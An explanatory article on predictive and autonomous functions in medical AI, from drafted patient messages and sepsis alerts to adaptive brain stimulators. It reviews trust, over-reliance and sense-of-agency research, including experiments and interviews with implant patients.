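# Predictive functions in medical AI: trust, the sense of agency and over-reliance

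## What predictive functions in medicine do, and how far they act on their own

Predictive functions in medical AI infer what a user needs or intends and offer or do something before the user asks. They include warnings that a patient is getting worse, draft notes and messages, orders that wait for a doctor's approval, and implants that adjust treatment on their own. Hospitals have run some of them for more than a decade, while others reached doctors and patients only in 2025 and 2026. Researchers study them in medicine, psychology, ethics and human-factors engineering, which deals with how people work with machines.

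When doctors at Memorial Hermann, a hospital group in Houston, review a test result in the records system, they may find a plain-language message to the patient already drafted, which they can edit before sending. The drafting tool, Art, comes from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records. Memorial Hermann (2026) reports that its staff have written over 55,000 messages with Art, that starting from a draft saves an average of nine seconds per message, and that patients send 32% fewer follow-up messages in those cases. These are the group's own figures, and if doctors tend to use the drafts for simpler results, that would explain part of the drop.

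The other case is a person with Parkinson's disease and a deep brain stimulator, an implant that sends electrical signals into the brain to ease symptoms. A clinician adjusts a conventional stimulator's settings at an appointment. Medtronic (2025) announced in February of that year that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its adaptive version, which reads the patient's brain activity and adjusts the stimulation in real time. More than 40,000 people worldwide have Medtronic's Percept stimulators, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic's adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease*, but not all of them necessarily use the adaptive function. Nobody asks the patient before each change. Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) point out in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* that the patient probably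 does not notice the changes either.

The user is a doctor in one case and a patient in the other. The doctor in Houston uses decision support, software that gives a clinician an alert, score, suggestion or draft about a particular patient. The person with Parkinson's has a closed-loop device, which measures a bodily signal and adjusts treatment by itself in response. The doctor can compare the draft with the test result and delete it, but any mistake the doctor misses affects the patient. The person with the implant is directly affected by its mistakes and may have nothing to read or compare. Both systems act first, meaning they carry out or prepare a step before the user has decided on it. They can do this by inferring what the user needs now, without forecasting the future.

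### A ladder of initiative

Predictive functions differ in how much they do before a person decides. Six rungs cover the range, from the least initiative to the most.

1. **Answers when asked.** A clinician tells Epic's charting tool by voice to format the history of an illness as a bulleted list, and the tool does it. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live* describes the feature, which Epic released in February 2026. Nothing here is predictive yet.
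2. **Alerts unasked.** Models at the University of Kansas Health System scan medical records for early signs of sepsis, a fast-moving and life-threatening reaction to an infection, and flag the patient to staff, according to KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026).
3. **Pre-selects or drafts.** Epic's charting tool also listens to the visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders that fit the conversation. One product can therefore occupy several rungs.
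4. **Acts unless vetoed.** The system announces a step and takes it unless the user uses a veto, the power to stop or reverse it. One of the 23 researchers whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed imagined a brain stimulator that would alert the patient before turning itself down, so that the patient could override it. This was a suggestion for a future design.
5. **Acts and reports.** Automated insulin pumps can change the dose on a glucose forecast and show the change on a screen.
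6. **Acts silently.** Developers of AI-driven cochlear implants want the software to work in the background without any action by the user, as van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues (2024) found in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*. Such software suppresses noise and follows a target voice, which means that it has to infer what the wearer wants to hear.

The big change comes between drafting an order and acting unless vetoed, because it reverses what happens when a doctor overlooks the order. If a busy doctor misses an order that is waiting for approval, the patient does not get the drug, but if the doctor misses a notice that the order will go out in ten minutes, the patient gets it.

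The American Medical Association draws a similar line in *CPT Appendix S*, its guidance for billing codes, which it revised in May 2026. The appendix divides "autonomous" software into three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a clinician must accept or reject. Level II software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop the impending action, for instance by giving an alert. Level III software starts the treatment itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes. A plain risk score, such as a sepsis score, falls into a lower category, "augmentative", because it contains no conclusion about what to do. No level covers software that acts silently towards clinicians, since even Level III requires them to oversee the software and review its performance. Software can still act silently towards the patient, however. For example, an adaptive stimulator that stores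 its recordings can report its actions to the clinician but not to the patient.

Suppliers are working on more autonomous systems. Epic plans a platform for building AI agents that reason and act across a hospital's workflows, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* (2026). Few such systems have been tested yet. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) found only a few examples of networks of such agents tested in healthcare.

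### Initiative and automation

Engineers had ranked machines by their independence long before this. The best-known scheme is the ten-point scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At the lowest level, the human does everything. At successive levels in the middle, the computer suggests one option, carries it out if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Over the next three levels, the computer acts and then always informs the human, does so only on request, or does so only if it "decides" to. At the highest level, it acts without regard to the human. The upper half of the ladder of initiative follows this scale closely.

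More usefully, the paper divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking over part of their work. The doctor in Houston, for example, used to write messages and now edits them.

| System | Who makes the first move | Gathers information | Analyses it | Decides | Acts |
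|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | System | System | System | Clinician | Clinician |
| Charting tool that queues orders | System, during the visit | System | System | Clinician, starting from a proposed order | Clinician approves the order |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | Patient | System | System | System, with physician review at first | System |
| Adaptive brain stimulator | System | System | System | System | System |

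The prescription scheme in the third row shows why initiative and automation should be kept apart. In December 2025 Utah began letting software from a startup, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The patient requests a renewal online. The software then reviews the prescription history, asks the patient clinical questions and, if the renewal seems appropriate, sends it straight to a pharmacy, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes. Doubtful cases go to a physician. Physicians also review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, after which the software is to handle that class alone. The scheme is very highly automated, but it does nothing until a patient asks, whereas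 the sepsis alert comes unasked and leaves the whole decision to the staff.

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone puts them into effect, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Alerts and drafts fit this advice. The Utah scheme will not fit it once the review phase ends. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state officials waived the legal requirements that stood in the scheme's way and that the FDA has signalled no plan to intervene. Clinicians cannot approve each change an adaptive stimulator makes, because it adjusts from moment to moment. It runs instead on standing consent, which is permission given once, in advance, for a system to act repeatedly.

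### How often a prediction is right

All the levels from the alert upwards depend on an inference that may be wrong. A system can miss a patient who is ill or flag one who is not. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom it does not flag. A doctor who has just received an alert needs a third measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct.

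Suppose that a hospital runs an alert on 1,000 patients and that 2% of them, or 20, have the illness. With a sensitivity of 80%, the system flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. With a specificity of 90%, it correctly passes over 882 of the 980 others and wrongly flags 98. The staff receive 114 alerts, and

positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 16 ÷ (16 + 98) ≈ 14%.

About six alerts in seven are false, although both of the system's headline figures look respectable. This happens because the illness is rare, so a tenth of the healthy patients outnumber four fifths of the ill ones. If 20% of the patients were ill and nothing else changed, the same system would produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, and two thirds of its alerts would be correct. A hospital therefore cannot judge the value of an alert by a figure from another hospital, or even another ward, where the illness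 is more common.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The system in the example is right about 898 of 1,000 patients, or roughly 90%. A system that never raised an alert would be right about 980 of them, but it would be useless. Only 4 of the 886 patients without an alert are ill, so a doctor who assumes that a patient without an alert doesn't have the illness will nearly always be right. However, the system still misses those 4 patients, who make up a fifth of everyone with the illness.

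The harm from a false alert depends on how far the system acts on its own. If the system only alerts, 98 false alerts mean 98 interruptions, which are a nuisance and might lead people to stop paying attention. If the same system started treatment unless somebody vetoed it, up to 98 people could receive a drug they did not need.

In the first five months of the Utah pilot, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 91% is a kind of positive predictive value, measured against the physicians' opinion. Without their review, about one in eleven recommended renewals would have gone to the pharmacy against a physician's judgement. It is unknown how many of those renewals would have done harm. The sample was small and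 the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the figure is a first indication at best.

### Control, trust and the central question

Ranisch and Salloch start from the standard philosophical definition of agency as the capacity to act intentionally. The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and, through it, an outcome. This experience can be mistaken. For example, a patient whose hand steadies because her implant has just adjusted itself may feel that she steadied it. Autonomy is a person's capacity to govern her actions by her own reasons and values, and it does not depend on feeling in control at every moment. Someone who carefully chooses an adaptive implant because she is tired of thinking about her symptoms exercises her autonomy, even though she will not feel that she causes the individual adjustments. Engineers also call machines autonomous, meaning only that they run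 with little or no human intervention. A device that is more autonomous in this sense may reduce or increase its user's autonomy.

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on someone or something that could let one down, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or lack of output. A nurse may doubt a sepsis alert but follow it because the hospital's protocol requires it. Conversely, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that evaluators often rated AI-drafted replies as highly as clinicians' own, or higher, but few clinicians in live pilots used the drafts. Opinion surveys are therefore poor evidence of what people do at work. Over-reliance means following a system when one's own judgement or a check would have done better, and under-reliance means not following it when it would have done better. In the example of the 1,000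 patients, treating all 114 flagged patients without examining them would be over-reliance. Ignoring every alert because most are false would be under-reliance, since 16 of the flagged patients are ill.

When a predictive system acts before people do, much of what they gain is time. Chris Harper, the chief information officer of the Kansas health system, told KCUR that the aim was for caregivers to "get ahead of certain types of illness". Adaptive stimulation can spare a patient from waiting for the next appointment after a bad spell. But the time saving is not assured. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that replies at Columbia University's medical centre went out faster when clinicians used the AI's drafts, but slower overall after the tool was introduced. The losses are harder to count. A doctor who begins with a finished draft may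 never work out what she would have written herself. A patient who does not know that her implant has changed its setting cannot object to the change, and may not be able to tell whether the device is the reason she is having a good morning.

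## The sense of agency, and what happens to it when a machine acts first

People use cues such as timing and success to infer that they have caused something, mostly without noticing, rather than perceiving it directly. A machine that acts first changes those cues, so a patient may credit herself with a steadiness that her implant produced. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied this in experiments where volunteers press buttons, steer cursors or supervise a simulated aircraft. In this section, "users" means those volunteers, not clinicians or patients.

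### How people know that they did something

The best-known explanation is the comparator account, which Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada use to interpret their results in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021). When a person moves, her brain predicts the result of the movement and compares the prediction with what her senses register. She experiences the result as her own doing when the two match, and less so when they differ. Someone who pushes a joystick to the left expects the cursor to go left at once, and if it follows half a second late, she begins to suspect that something else is moving it.

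A comparison of this kind cannot explain every case. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues. A participant wore a smock and kept her arms at her sides, while an experimenter behind her reached forward through the sleeves. Participants felt that they had some control over the experimenter's arms, especially if they heard each movement announced beforehand. They had made no movement whose result they could predict, so the feeling must have come from something else.

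Wegner thought that people infer whether they caused an event from how their thoughts relate to it. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) sets out his three conditions for this inference. Priority means the intention comes immediately before the action, and the action before the outcome. Consistency means the outcome fits what the person expected. Exclusivity means the person's own thoughts are the only apparent cause.

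A machine that acts first violates priority if it acts before the user has formed an intention, consistency if it does something she did not expect, and exclusivity if she notices it at work. A device that reports every adjustment is therefore likely to make its user feel less like the cause of her improvement, even though, unlike a silent device, it gives her a chance to object.

The sense of agency also has two parts, which can differ. The feeling of agency is immediate and unreflective. A person who types a letter and sees it appear has this feeling, and is most likely to notice it when the letter fails to appear. The judgement of agency is the conclusion a person reaches afterwards by reasoning. If a colleague asks her the next day who sent an email to the wrong address, she works it out from what she remembers and what she knows about the software. Researchers measure the judgement by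 asking people to rate, for example, how far they caused a movement. They cannot measure the feeling in the same way, because the question makes people reflect.

### Measuring a feeling by its timing

The usual way around this problem is to measure intentional binding, an effect that Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. People perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they were. Researchers take a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

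In *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013), 19 volunteers pressed a button and heard a beep 250 milliseconds (ms) later. On average they perceived the interval as 207 ms, a binding of 43 ms. When they caused the beep by tapping their own arm, they perceived it as 141 ms.

The simpler way to measure binding is to ask people how long the interval was. The more elaborate way uses a clock whose single hand goes round in about two and a half seconds. Participants report where the hand was when they acted or when they heard a tone. Because everyone misjudges such moments a little, researchers also test each event alone and subtract:

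shift = error when both events occur − error when the event occurs alone.

Nagai et al. (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, used this method with 48 volunteers, who pressed a switch and heard a tone 250 ms later. The volunteers perceived the press 36 ms later and the tone 86 ms earlier than when each occurred alone, so the interval seemed to shrink by 122 ms, or nearly half.

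Researchers dispute whether binding measures agency at all. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper, collects the main objections. Researchers have found binding between events linked by a mechanical cause, and binding is not always weaker when something else moves a person's finger than when the person moves it. In one experiment, giving people a choice of action changed their ratings of agency but not their binding. One rival explanation is that people perceive two events as closer together when they believe the events belong to the same causal sequence, whoever started it.

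The results of Nagai et al. add to these doubts. In one condition the volunteers did nothing and received a weak electrical stimulus that moved no muscle, followed by a tone. They still placed the tone 72 ms too early, almost as much as when they pressed the switch themselves. Only the shift in the perceived time of the action separated voluntary presses (36 ms) from presses forced by electrical stimulation (13 ms). Nagai and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar stimulus helped people to predict the tone, or that the instructions led them to connect the two. Binding is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing when it changes between conditions of the same experiment and people's ratings change with it.

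### Why help can raise or lower the sense of agency

A predictive function can reduce a user's sense of agency even when it is right about what the user wants. In 2012 Coyle and colleagues asked volunteers to hit targets on a screen with a mouse as quickly and accurately as they could, while an algorithm inferred which target they wanted and drew the pointer toward it. The help ranged over four levels, from none to very obvious. Each hit caused a beep after a random interval, and the volunteers estimated how long the interval was. According to Coyle, people kept their sense of agency up to a certain level of help and lost some of it beyond that, even though the computer had correctly inferred their target.

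Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found a steadier decline. Thirteen people at a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At higher levels, the computer took over first the choice, then the setting as well, and finally the button. At each higher level, participants gave longer estimates of the time between the engagement and the message that the conflict was over. They also gave lower ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

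The third level is the most instructive for medicine. The participants still pressed the button, as they did when they controlled everything, and the aircraft did not turn until they pressed it. But they felt less agency, because the computer had done the choosing and setting. A doctor who approves an order that a charting tool has queued is in a similar position. The experiment was small, with nine trials per person at each level, and automation made no significant difference to the time estimates when the result came after only 750 ms. But the ratings and the time estimates showed the same pattern, so the finding is less likely to be a quirk of either measure.

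Ueda and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar, while the computer reduced the error on the screen by a fixed percentage. With 33% automation, a participant who was 30 pixels off saw a cursor that was about 20 pixels off. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they felt they had over the cursor. They felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. Their ratings at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from those without automation, and were lower only at 95% and 100%.

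The two results are consistent if people's sense of agency depends on both success and involvement. In the joystick task, participants had to stay involved, because the cursor vanished if they stopped moving it for more than a second. A modest correction brought the cursor closer to where they were trying to put it and was hard to distinguish from good steering, so they took credit for the better result. When the computer's share of control became very large, they noticed that the cursor no longer followed their hands. Their ratings of their own performance kept rising as the automation increased, so they could see that things were going well, but they no longer felt that this was their doing. In the aircraft task, each level of automation removed a whole step from the participant's work. There was no continuous movement for the computer to improve, so nothing made up for the loss of involvement.

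The joystick participants did not know that the computer was helping them, but this may not fully explain the result. Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more agency with help even after the researchers had told them about it. The questions also differed, since feeling that a cursor is under control is not the same as feeling that one has caused an aircraft to turn. The 90% figure is the share of the error that the computer removed, not the share of the decisions it made, so it is not a target for designers. A tool that tidies a doctor's own sentences as she types resembles the joystick task, while one that produces a finished note for her resembles the autopilot.

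### When the machine moves the muscle

Electrical muscle stimulation makes a muscle contract by passing a current through electrodes on the skin. A machine can use it to perform the user's own movement before she does, which gives researchers an unusually pure case of a machine that acts first.

Kasahara and colleagues asked 12 people to tap a target on a touchscreen as fast as possible, 50 times each. A stimulator moved the participant's ring finger at a random moment between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after it, and vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling it caused. After every tap, the participants rated their agency from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). Without the stimulator, they reacted in 267 ms on average.

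When the stimulation coincided with the target, to within 10 ms, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 ms after the target, the rating was 6.81, but the machine was by then no faster than the person. What mattered was how much time the machine gained on the participant's usual reaction. With a gain of up to 80 ms, the ratings averaged 5.13, and with a gain of 160 ms they averaged 1.89. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the data, which one can write as

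A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(g − t₀))),

where A is the sense of agency on a scale from 0 to 1, g is the time gained in milliseconds, k determines how steeply agency falls, and t₀ is the gain at which half of it is left. For all participants together, k was 0.017 and t₀ was 77.6 ms. With these values, A is 0.79 when the machine gains nothing, 0.49 when it gains 80 ms and 0.20 when it gains 160 ms.

Kasahara and colleagues recommend a gain of about 80 ms because it gives speed and agency equal weight. In the formula, however, 80 ms is at the middle of the curve, where a slightly larger gain greatly reduces people's sense of agency.

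A second experiment with 12 new people confirmed that some agency was missing when the machine made the tap about 80 ms earlier. They rated their agency higher in this case than when the machine fired as soon as the target appeared, but lower than when they tapped by themselves and felt only a tingle. When the researchers told them to relax and let the machine tap at the same moment, the average rating was 1.1. The current and its timing were the same as before, but the people were not trying to tap, so the machine can give its user a sense of agency only if she already intends what it does.

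Participants in these experiments always intended the movement the machine produced, because there was only one thing to do. When people can choose between actions, a machine will sometimes predict the wrong one. Three later experiments tested ways to speed people up while taking over less of the movement.

Nagai et al. triggered the stimulator once the user had begun to act. Seventeen participants held a switch down, released it when they wished and pressed it again as quickly as possible. The stimulation came between 0 and 100 ms after the release. Participants rated their agency lower at all six timings than when they received a stimulus that caused no movement, but higher than when the machine pressed the switch without them.

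The researchers chose a delay of 20 ms because it sped up the press and was the only one with a significant shift in the perceived time of the action. This choice looks fragile, because the average shift at 20 ms was 23 ms, exactly the same as when people pressed unaided, where it was not significant. At 60 ms the shift was larger, at 31 ms, but also not significant. Only the 20 ms shift reached significance because participants varied less at that delay. In a final test, ten men reacted to a light with the 20 ms delay. They pressed faster and did not rate their agency significantly lower than in the unaided condition, but ten people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of agency.

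Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025), in *Primed Action*, avoided forcing any movement. They applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement, aiming to make the brain readier to send its own command. The pulse was too weak to move the hand or cause any sensation in it. The 12 participants rated their agency well above their ratings for muscle stimulation, and not significantly below those for a sham pulse to an unrelated part of the brain. The main test found no significant difference in reaction times, but a second analysis, which accounted for variation from trial to trial, suggested that the pulse made participants about 8 ms faster. The method may have preserved agency because it had so little effect.

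In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) took the signal from the user's muscle. A muscle becomes electrically active some tens of milliseconds before it produces movement. Their device detects this activity and stimulates the same muscle within about 0.3 ms, making it contract faster than it would on its own. In a simple reaction test, 12 participants took 175 ms with the device and 199 ms without it.

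The researchers then had the participant decide whether to tap. She was supposed to tap if a light was green, but not if it was red. They compared the new device with the older method, which fires at a fixed moment regardless of what the user intends.

| | Fires after the muscle signal | Fires at a fixed moment |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rating, green light (1–7) | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Agency rating, red light (1–7) | 6.1 | 1.5 |
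| Correct responses | 89.2% | 50.4% |
| Reaction time, green light | 242 ms | 232 ms |

Half of the lights were red, so a machine that always taps is right about half the time. The participants could hardly ever stop it, because it fired 179 ms after the light on average, and they needed 258 ms to respond to a green light unaided. They were free to resist, but the movement began before most of them could have finished deciding. One participant reported having "just stopped paying attention".

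The device that waited for the muscle signal made mistakes too, mostly by firing when it should not have. Its main drawback, however, was that it saved only about 16 ms on the green lights, compared with the 80 ms that Kasahara and colleagues aimed for, because it could speed up the movement but not the decision. In the terms of the previous section, it does not act first, since the user has already decided by the time it starts. Most predictive functions in medicine, by contrast, save time because they do not wait for a decision, and a doctor's judgement about a patient produces no early electrical signal that a computer could wait for.

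### Telling a computer to act

Some systems start only when the user gives an instruction, then carry out the rest of the task themselves. In two online experiments, Didion and colleagues tested whether people feel that they cause what follows. They built on earlier work with pairs of people, in which one person's action prompted the other to act. The person who acted first showed binding for the other's action but not for the final outcome.

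In the first experiment, 36 participants pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In half of the trials, the participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the rest, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. After each trial, they estimated one of three intervals. They underestimated the interval between the key press and the beep, estimated the one between the beep and the voice about correctly, and overestimated the one between the voice and the movement. It made no difference whether they had chosen the direction.

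The second experiment, with 50 people, was simpler. A key press led directly to the voice, and a ghost then moved left or right, which won or lost the participant ten points. Participants also rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the ghost to move. Again they showed binding between the key press and the voice, but none between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction again made no difference to binding, but it made a large difference to the ratings. Participants mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they had not when the computer had chosen, even if they won points.

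Didion and colleagues conclude that people do not immediately feel that they cause the outcome of an instruction, but judge that they do if the instruction was specific and the outcome mattered to them. The first claim has weaker support than the second because the later interval ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, so it neither began nor ended with an action by the participant. Participants did not estimate the whole time from the key press to the movement, and there was no condition in which the key moved the ghost directly.

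The statistical method is also a reason for some caution, because the researchers first removed the effect of interval length, which leaves errors that average about zero across all the intervals. If people underestimate one interval on this measure, they must overestimate another. The difference between the two intervals is therefore more reliable than the claim that the later one showed no binding, although the researchers report a similar pattern in the raw estimates from the first experiment.

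The ratings also have a gap because the participants almost never chose to lose points, so the researchers had to leave those trials out. The experiment shows that people take credit for a good result they specifically asked for, but not whether they would own up to a bad one, which matters more for responsibility in medicine.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Several of these experiments gave people a sense of agency over things they did not control. One participant in Kasahara and colleagues' study said of the taps given the top rating, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS" (the muscle stimulation). In many of those trials, the machine had been faster than the participant. The people who wore the smock in Wegner's experiment controlled nothing, and those in the joystick task felt just as much in control when the computer was removing nine tenths of their error.

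Stage magicians similarly influence choices with a technique called forcing, in which they steer a spectator towards a particular card while she believes that she picked it freely. Toida argues from this that researchers should ask separately whether people attribute the decision, the action and the outcome to themselves. Someone who picks up an object because an experimenter told her to may feel that the action and its outcome are hers but that the decision is not. A doctor who signs a pre-filled order performs the click, but neither the click nor her feeling about it is enough to establish whether the decision was hers.

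A feeling of control affects behaviour even when it is an illusion. Didion and colleagues note that gamblers place higher bets when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution to the control of a machine may be enough to maintain the operator's sense of agency. If so, a designer could satisfy users with a share of control too small to prevent any harm. Real control can also fail to strengthen the sense of agency. Volunteers determined where the ghost went when they chose its direction, but their binding was no stronger than when the computer chose. A rating for agency, high or low, is therefore poor evidence of whether a system leaves its user in control.

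It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to medicine. Each experiment involved 10 to 50 people, most of them young, who performed simple tasks with trivial stakes. The results usually followed within a second, and within little more than two seconds even in the aircraft task. A doctor who responds to a sepsis alert may wait hours for the outcome, which also depends on nurses, drugs and the illness. Her brain has no precise prediction to compare with the result. Her considered judgement of agency probably matters more than the immediate feeling, and binding cannot measure that judgement. Didion and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for weightier tasks such as computer-supported surgery.

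A patient with an adaptive brain stimulator is in a situation somewhat closer to the laboratory experiments, since she moves her own hand and sees the result at once. Her device changes how easily she can move, so it is more like the weak magnetic pulse than the muscle stimulator, which made the finger tap a screen. But the device acts for months or years, and an experiment lasting about an hour cannot show what that is like, so researchers have had to ask patients.

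## Patients whose devices predict and act for them

Some patients have lived for months or years with a device that predicts what their body needs or is about to do. Some of these devices, such as an experimental implant for epilepsy, warn the patient and let her decide how to respond. Others, such as adaptive brain stimulators and automated insulin pumps, adjust the treatment automatically. In this section, "the user" means the patient, although some of the evidence comes from researchers and developers speaking about patients.

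### How the devices sense, predict and act

Fifteen Australians whose epilepsy did not respond well to drugs received the seizure-warning implant in its first human trial. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded electrical activity, and a wire carried the signal down the neck to a unit below the collarbone. At first the researchers only collected recordings, which they used to build an algorithm for each patient. The algorithm then monitored the signal for patterns that seemed to come before that patient's seizures. When it detected one, a handheld device lit up or made a sound. The implant only gave warnings, and the patient could take medication, go somewhere safe or ignore them.

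An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease usually responds to beta activity, a brain rhythm it measures in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Cui, Choi and colleagues explain in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2026) that too much beta activity goes with worse movement symptoms. In one common mode, the device raises the current when beta activity exceeds an upper threshold, lowers it when beta activity falls below a lower threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A clinician also sets limits on the current. For one man in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* (2026), the limits on the left side of the brain were 0.8 and 1.2 milliamperes.

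The patient can't intervene in each adjustment. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation timed to gait phase improves walking* (2025) describes an experimental system that changes the stimulation within a single step, in less than a second. But a researcher whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed said that trial patients could use a controller to switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation at any time.

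Automated insulin delivery, which treats type 1 diabetes, leaves the user more room to intervene. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm forecasts the level, and a pump gives more or less insulin in response. Most current systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still has to enter meals. Glucose changes over minutes and hours, so the user has time to check the reading, eat something, add a dose or turn the automation off.

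Some pumps also prompt the user before they act. *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2026), a review of randomised trials, describes one trial that compared two algorithms for exercise, one that adjusted insulin automatically and one that waited for the user to answer a prompt. In another trial, the participant or an investigator changed the suggested dose in 54.5% of the events the system correctly detected, though the average change was only 0.35 units.

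### Six people with a seizure-warning implant

Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 trial patients, five in person and one by email. Four (Patients 1, 2, 5 and 6) said the device had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1 could "push on" with activities such as cricket. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

Patient 3 fared much worse. She had had seizures since she was sixteen and had coped by pretending that her epilepsy did not exist. She said the device was "always beeping and always red". It made her feel sick all the time and different from everyone else, and she felt that she had no control over what she was going to do. She became depressed, as she had been before the trial. A warning that is nearly always on is not useful, because it cannot help a patient tell a dangerous hour from a safe one, and it still reminds her that she is ill.

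Patient 6 had the opposite experience. At first the device was "like an alien", but in time it became part of her, and she said that with it she had found herself. She could bake, shower and make decisions without worrying about a seizure.

Gilbert and colleagues describe both women's experiences as self-estrangement, a break with the person they had been. They call it "deteriorative" in Patient 3 and "restorative" in Patient 6. They worry about the restorative kind too, because Patient 6 said that nothing could stop her, and she may have been overestimating what she could do. The worry is reasonable, since the implant predicted seizures but did not prevent them. If it missed one, a patient who had stopped taking precautions in the shower could be in more danger than before.

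The six interviews show that the same device can make one patient feel in control and another feel helpless, but not how common either reaction is. Nor can they establish that the implant caused Patient 3's depression, since she had been depressed before and nobody knows how she would have felt without it. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not generalise, yet they suggest that doctors might refuse such implants to people who already struggle to see themselves as ill. One patient's distress is weak grounds for excluding a whole group. Gilbert and colleagues also propose preparing patients for such changes before surgery, which would leave the choice to the patients.

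### What a prediction does to a person's story

The implant did not stimulate anyone's brain, so any effect it had on these patients' sense of themselves may have come largely from the information it gave them. Postan (2020), in *Narrative Devices*, suggests how this could happen. In her view, a person's identity is the story they tell about who they are, which they keep revising. The story serves them well if it makes sense to them and to the people around them, fits their experience of their own body, and describes someone they can bear to be. Information about the brain can add to the story or change how they interpret what is already in it.

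This explains why the same kind of warning had different effects. Patient 3's story left out epilepsy, and the warnings contradicted it many times a day. Patient 6 had always regarded her epilepsy as an opponent, and the warnings gave her a way to live with it. Patient 1 said that the device had not changed him as a person, but he felt more in control and relied less on his relatives. Postan counts this as a real development in his story, while Gilbert and colleagues do not find a change.

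Gilbert and colleagues see an abrupt transition to a new identity in Patient 6 and consider it an ethical concern even though she welcomed it. Postan replies that people's stories always change, sometimes dramatically, and that a change does harm only if the person can no longer make sense of herself. Patient 6's account fits Postan's view better, because she described growing into the device gradually and could explain how she had changed. But Postan did no new interviews, and a few quotations are not enough to establish what kind of change someone went through.

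Her argument also implies that accuracy matters for a reason unrelated to seizures. If the predictions are unreliable, a patient may build her view of herself on something false and later find that it does not fit her life. But a patient has some freedom in how she interprets a warning, as Patient 4 showed by ignoring his. Postan contrasts this with the direct effects of brain stimulation, which a patient cannot escape by interpreting them differently.

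### What researchers fear and what patients want

Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, 57% of whom raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over adaptive stimulation. More mentioned data privacy (91%) and safety (83%). One researcher imagined a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who has a wonderful weekend at a family wedding. The device misclassifies her happiness as hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, and turns the stimulation down, so her depression or compulsions return. Another researcher thought patients would mind automatic control more if it affected their mood, because they can regard a tremor as a malfunction but a mood as part of themselves.

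Giving patients more control is not always the best solution. Stimulation for OCD can act on the brain's reward system, and some researchers feared that patients would overuse it if they could turn it up themselves. Other researchers did not want clinicians to be able to change the settings whenever they liked. One researcher said that patients trusted the research team and did not feel there was any problem with their agency.

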